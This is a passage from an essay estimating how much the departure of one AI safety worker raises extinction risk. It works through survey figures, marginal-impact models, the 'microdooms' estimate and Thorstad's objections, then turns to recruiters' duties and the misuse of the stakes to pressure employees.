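| 59 summit guests, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, any cause | 25% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI, no deadline | 5% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |
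| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |

More discussion may not close these gaps. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that concerned and sceptical forecasters, whose estimates were about 20 percentage points apart, did not move much towards each other in a structured debate.

### A worked example

Suppose that 2,000 people work in AI safety and that each doubling of the field lowers the risk by one percentage point. With *N* people, the risk is

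*R*(*N*) = *R*(2,000) − 0.01 × log₂(*N*/2,000),

and one more person lowers it by about 0.01/(*N* × ln 2). For a field of 2,000, that is 0.01/1,386, or about 7.2 in a million.

The figure of 7.2 in a million assumes that the person does an average amount of work for as long as the danger lasts, and that nobody else would have done that work. Keeping a real newcomer reduces the risk by less. If a replacement would do 70% as much good, and the newcomer has a 40% chance of leaving soon anyway, the figure falls to 7.2 × 0.3 × 0.6, or 1.3 in a million. If the field lost 100 such people in a year, the risk would rise by 0.013 percentage points.

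The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption (starting value) | Range tried | Reduction in risk, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of each doubling (1 point) | 0.01 to 5 points | 0.013 to 6.5 |
| Share of the work a replacement would not do (30%) | 5% to 100% | 0.22 to 4.3 |
| Size of the field (2,000) | 5,000 to 1,100 | 0.52 to 2.4 |
| Chance of staying (60%) | 30% to 90% | 0.65 to 1.9 |

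The result depends most on the assumed effect of a doubling, which changes it 500-fold. Replaceability changes it 20-fold, and the other two assumptions change it less than fivefold. The effect of a doubling also has the least evidence behind it.

The closest evidence comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if people carry on as now, but only five if people take practical precautions. The experts evidently think precautions would reduce the risks. But they counted outcomes as small as a million deaths or $100bn in losses as catastrophic. Governments and companies would also have to adopt the precautions, and a larger safety field might propose better ones without persuading anyone to use them.

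Someone who thinks the risk is small should also assume a smaller effect. One percentage point is 4% of the summit guests' 25% estimate. If each doubling removes 4% of whatever risk exists, the original 7.2 in a million falls to 1.4 in a million at the researchers' median estimate of 5%, and to 0.11 in a million at the superforecasters' 0.38%, which leaves out disempowerment. Doubt about the size of the risk can therefore make the loss of a newcomer about 66 times less serious, but does not by itself reduce it to zero.

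### The microdooms estimate

In 2023 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum estimated the effect of one more career in "microdooms". One microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. The post used three simple models:

- **Diminishing returns.** The field has 350 people and an ideal size of 100,000. Growing from nothing to the ideal size would lower the risk by 20 percentage points, with logarithmic returns. One more person averts 49 microdooms.
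- **Steady returns.** Growing from 350 people to 10,000 would lower the risk by 10 points, and everyone who joins adds the same amount. One more person averts about 10.
- **Unequal contributions.** The 350 people already lower the risk by 10 points, and a tenth of them do 90% of the good. The average person averts 286 microdooms, but the median person averts only 31.

The first model is close to the worked example. Its assumptions imply that each doubling lowers the risk by about 1.2 points, so the two differ mainly in the field size they assume. Using 2,000 people in the same formula reduces the result from 49 to 8.7. The third model instead estimates each person's share of the credit for what the whole field achieves. If one of the 350 left, colleagues might take over some of the work, and the risk would then rise by less than that person's share.

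The post called its models extremely naive and assumed that the risk was above 20%. It equated one microdoom with 8,000 deaths among the 8 billion people now alive. The best health charities can save a life for roughly $5,000, so averting one microdoom would be worth $40m. This conversion treats permanent disempowerment as though it killed everyone.

One reader replied with an old argument from the charity evaluator GiveWell that people should adjust an estimate heavily towards their sceptical starting point when it multiplies several guesses together, and that most adjust too little. GiveWell had uncovered more unjustified optimism the more closely it examined such estimates, even in global health, where results are much easier to check. Its argument is a good reason to distrust a figure of $40m for part of one career.

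### When more people add little or do harm

Returns may fall faster than the logarithmic models assume. Suppose each doubling of the field achieves half as much as the one before, so that growing from 2,000 people to 4,000 lowers the risk by one percentage point and growing from 4,000 to 8,000 lowers it by half a point. Growth beyond 2,000 people could then lower the risk by at most two points in total. This assumption makes little difference at the field's current size, but in a field of 8,000, one more person would lower the risk by 0.6 in a million, compared with 1.8 in a million under logarithmic returns. A shortage of supervisors could have a similar effect, since a newcomer whom nobody can supervise may add almost nothing.

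Some safety work may raise the risk. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it easier to sell, and the revenue can fund a more powerful successor. People who learn their skills in safety programmes sometimes go on to make AI more capable. If a quarter of the people the field kept each did three times as much harm as each of the others did good, keeping the group would have no net benefit. Nobody knows the real proportions, so the net effect of a doubling could be negative.

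Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne raise a more general worry in *AI Safety*, that safety efforts might make a disaster worse. This could happen if AI systems were bound to fail eventually, because fixing their smaller faults would then only postpone the failure until the systems were powerful enough to do more damage. The worry is much weaker if good safety work can prevent the failure altogether, or if people use the extra time to prepare.

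The field's direction may also matter more than its size. Suppose only half of the 2,000 people work on problems that affect the risk. Moving 100 of the others onto those problems would then do as much good as recruiting 200 more people split the same way.

Leaders disagree about the right direction. Summit guests whose median date for human-level AI was after 2032 tended to want less spent on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI. When guests were asked to choose up to three of 14 areas that most needed significantly more resources, advocacy and policy were among the most popular, while technical safety research came tenth, with 15% choosing it. If this ranking is right, the field should worry more about losing a good lobbyist than about losing another researcher, although most of its fellowships train people to do research.

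But direction is also a reason for the field to care about its culture. An outsider who thinks everyone is working on the wrong problem may be especially likely to feel unwanted and leave. The calculation would count this person as one average contributor, even though their argument might have redirected hundreds of others. Nobody has tested whether dissenters leave AI safety more often than people who agree with its priorities.

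### Small chances and the size of the future

The value at stake is even less certain than the effect of a doubling. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) examines a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who supposed that a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, which comes to 10¹⁶ lives. Lowering the risk of catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. On the same basis, keeping the newcomer in the worked example would be worth 13 billion lives.

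Thorstad objects that those future people will exist only if humanity also survives every later danger, so preventing one catastrophe may not be enough. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, or ten million centuries, the existential risk in each century would have to be below about two in a million. Yet many people who stress existential risk put it at 15% to 20% for this century.

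Another of his papers, *High risk, low reward*, uses a simple model in which every century has the same value, *v*, and the same risk, *r*. The expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which is only four centuries' worth if *r* is 20%. Lowering this century's risk by *f* is worth *fv*/*r*. For the newcomer, this comes to 6.5 millionths of a century, or about 52,000 lives if a century is worth 8 billion. Surprisingly, the model makes surviving this century worth less when every century is more dangerous.

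People who expect a very long future can reply that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer afterwards, so surviving this century could secure an enormous future. The paper describes this as the best reply but argues that the evidence for it is weak. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a response to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thought it overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. If he is right, the case for protecting the far future does not have to rely on tiny probabilities of survival.

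Even so, multiplying tiny probabilities by vast values can lead to strange conclusions. One reader of the microdooms estimate assumed that 10³⁶ people could live in the galaxy and calculated that each second of a typical safety researcher's time would be worth about 10²² lives, though the reader thought the real value was probably much lower. If people accepted such figures, almost any chance of affecting the far future would outweigh a guaranteed benefit to someone alive today. Some philosophers therefore reject expected value as a guide when probabilities are very small.

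This objection is stronger against one person's decision than against a funder's. Under the assumptions above, a government that could double the field would raise the chance of saving everyone by a whole percentage point, which is not tiny. A fellow deciding whether to stay would change that chance by only a few millionths. She can avoid the vast numbers by counting only people alive now, but she still has no way to check a figure such as 1.3 in a million against experience. The argument shows that losing capable people could be very serious if safety work is effective, but it provides little evidence that the work is effective.

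### What recruiters owe to the people they recruit

Newcomers who leave also matter for reasons that don't depend on estimating their effect on humanity's future. In *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI*, 80,000 Hours writes, "Your career is your best opportunity to reduce AI risk," and says that the field urgently needs many kinds of expertise. Some people respond to such appeals by leaving secure jobs, moving to another country or dropping out of university. If they fail to find work, they bear most of the consequences themselves. The field-builder who spent a summer at Constellation argued that those who encourage such decisions take on some responsibility for what happens to people afterwards.

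This responsibility falls on particular advisers, recruiters and funders, because a field as a whole cannot apologise to people or support them financially. Above all, they owe people an honest account of their chances. An adviser who tells a lawyer that AI safety needs her skills, but does not mention how few organisations are hiring lawyers, has misled her even if the field does need her skills. If the adviser warns her that nine out of ten people in her position fail, she can make her own choice, and the adviser owes her less if it goes badly. Recruiters can give such warnings only if they find out what happened to the people who tried and failed.

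They may also owe practical help, such as a frank explanation of a rejection, an introduction to an employer outside the field, or a grant that continues for a month or two after an attempt fails. Any such obligation is stronger if the recruiter pressed hard or the person gave up a lot, but it does not extend to a job. Hiring someone unsuitable out of guilt would be unfair to better candidates and might harm the work.

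This duty can apply even when the expected-value argument gives no reason to act. Suppose a recruiter persuades a teacher to leave his school and retrain for safety work, but the teacher turns out to have no aptitude for it. Humanity loses nothing when he leaves the field. The recruiter still owes him something, and could meet that obligation by helping him return to teaching.

### Using the stakes to make people stay

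The belief that every departure causes deaths can also do harm. A manager could take the 1.3 in a million from the worked example, multiply it by 8 billion and tell an exhausted employee that her resignation would cause about 10,000 deaths. If the manager left out replaceability and the chance that she would leave later anyway, the figure would rise to about 58,000. Both numbers depend on a guess about what happens when the field doubles in size, and she would have no way to dispute that guess.

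Pressing her would be wrong even if the number were accurate. She is entitled to give weight to her health, her family and her other plans, and a person who stays only out of guilt may do poor work in a job that someone else would gladly take. Managers can also dismiss any complaint by appealing to the same stakes, because bad management and even harassment look trivial beside human extinction. The woman in Bloomberg's report found this when her peers compared harassment with an AI apocalypse. Managers who can answer every complaint this way have little reason to fix anything, and other capable people may leave as a result.

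Employers can still be open about why they think the work matters. A manager might explain once what the organisation would lose, admit how uncertain that is, and then accept the employee's decision. Letting people go on good terms also makes it easier for them to return. Richard Möhn left alignment on good terms and returned within months.
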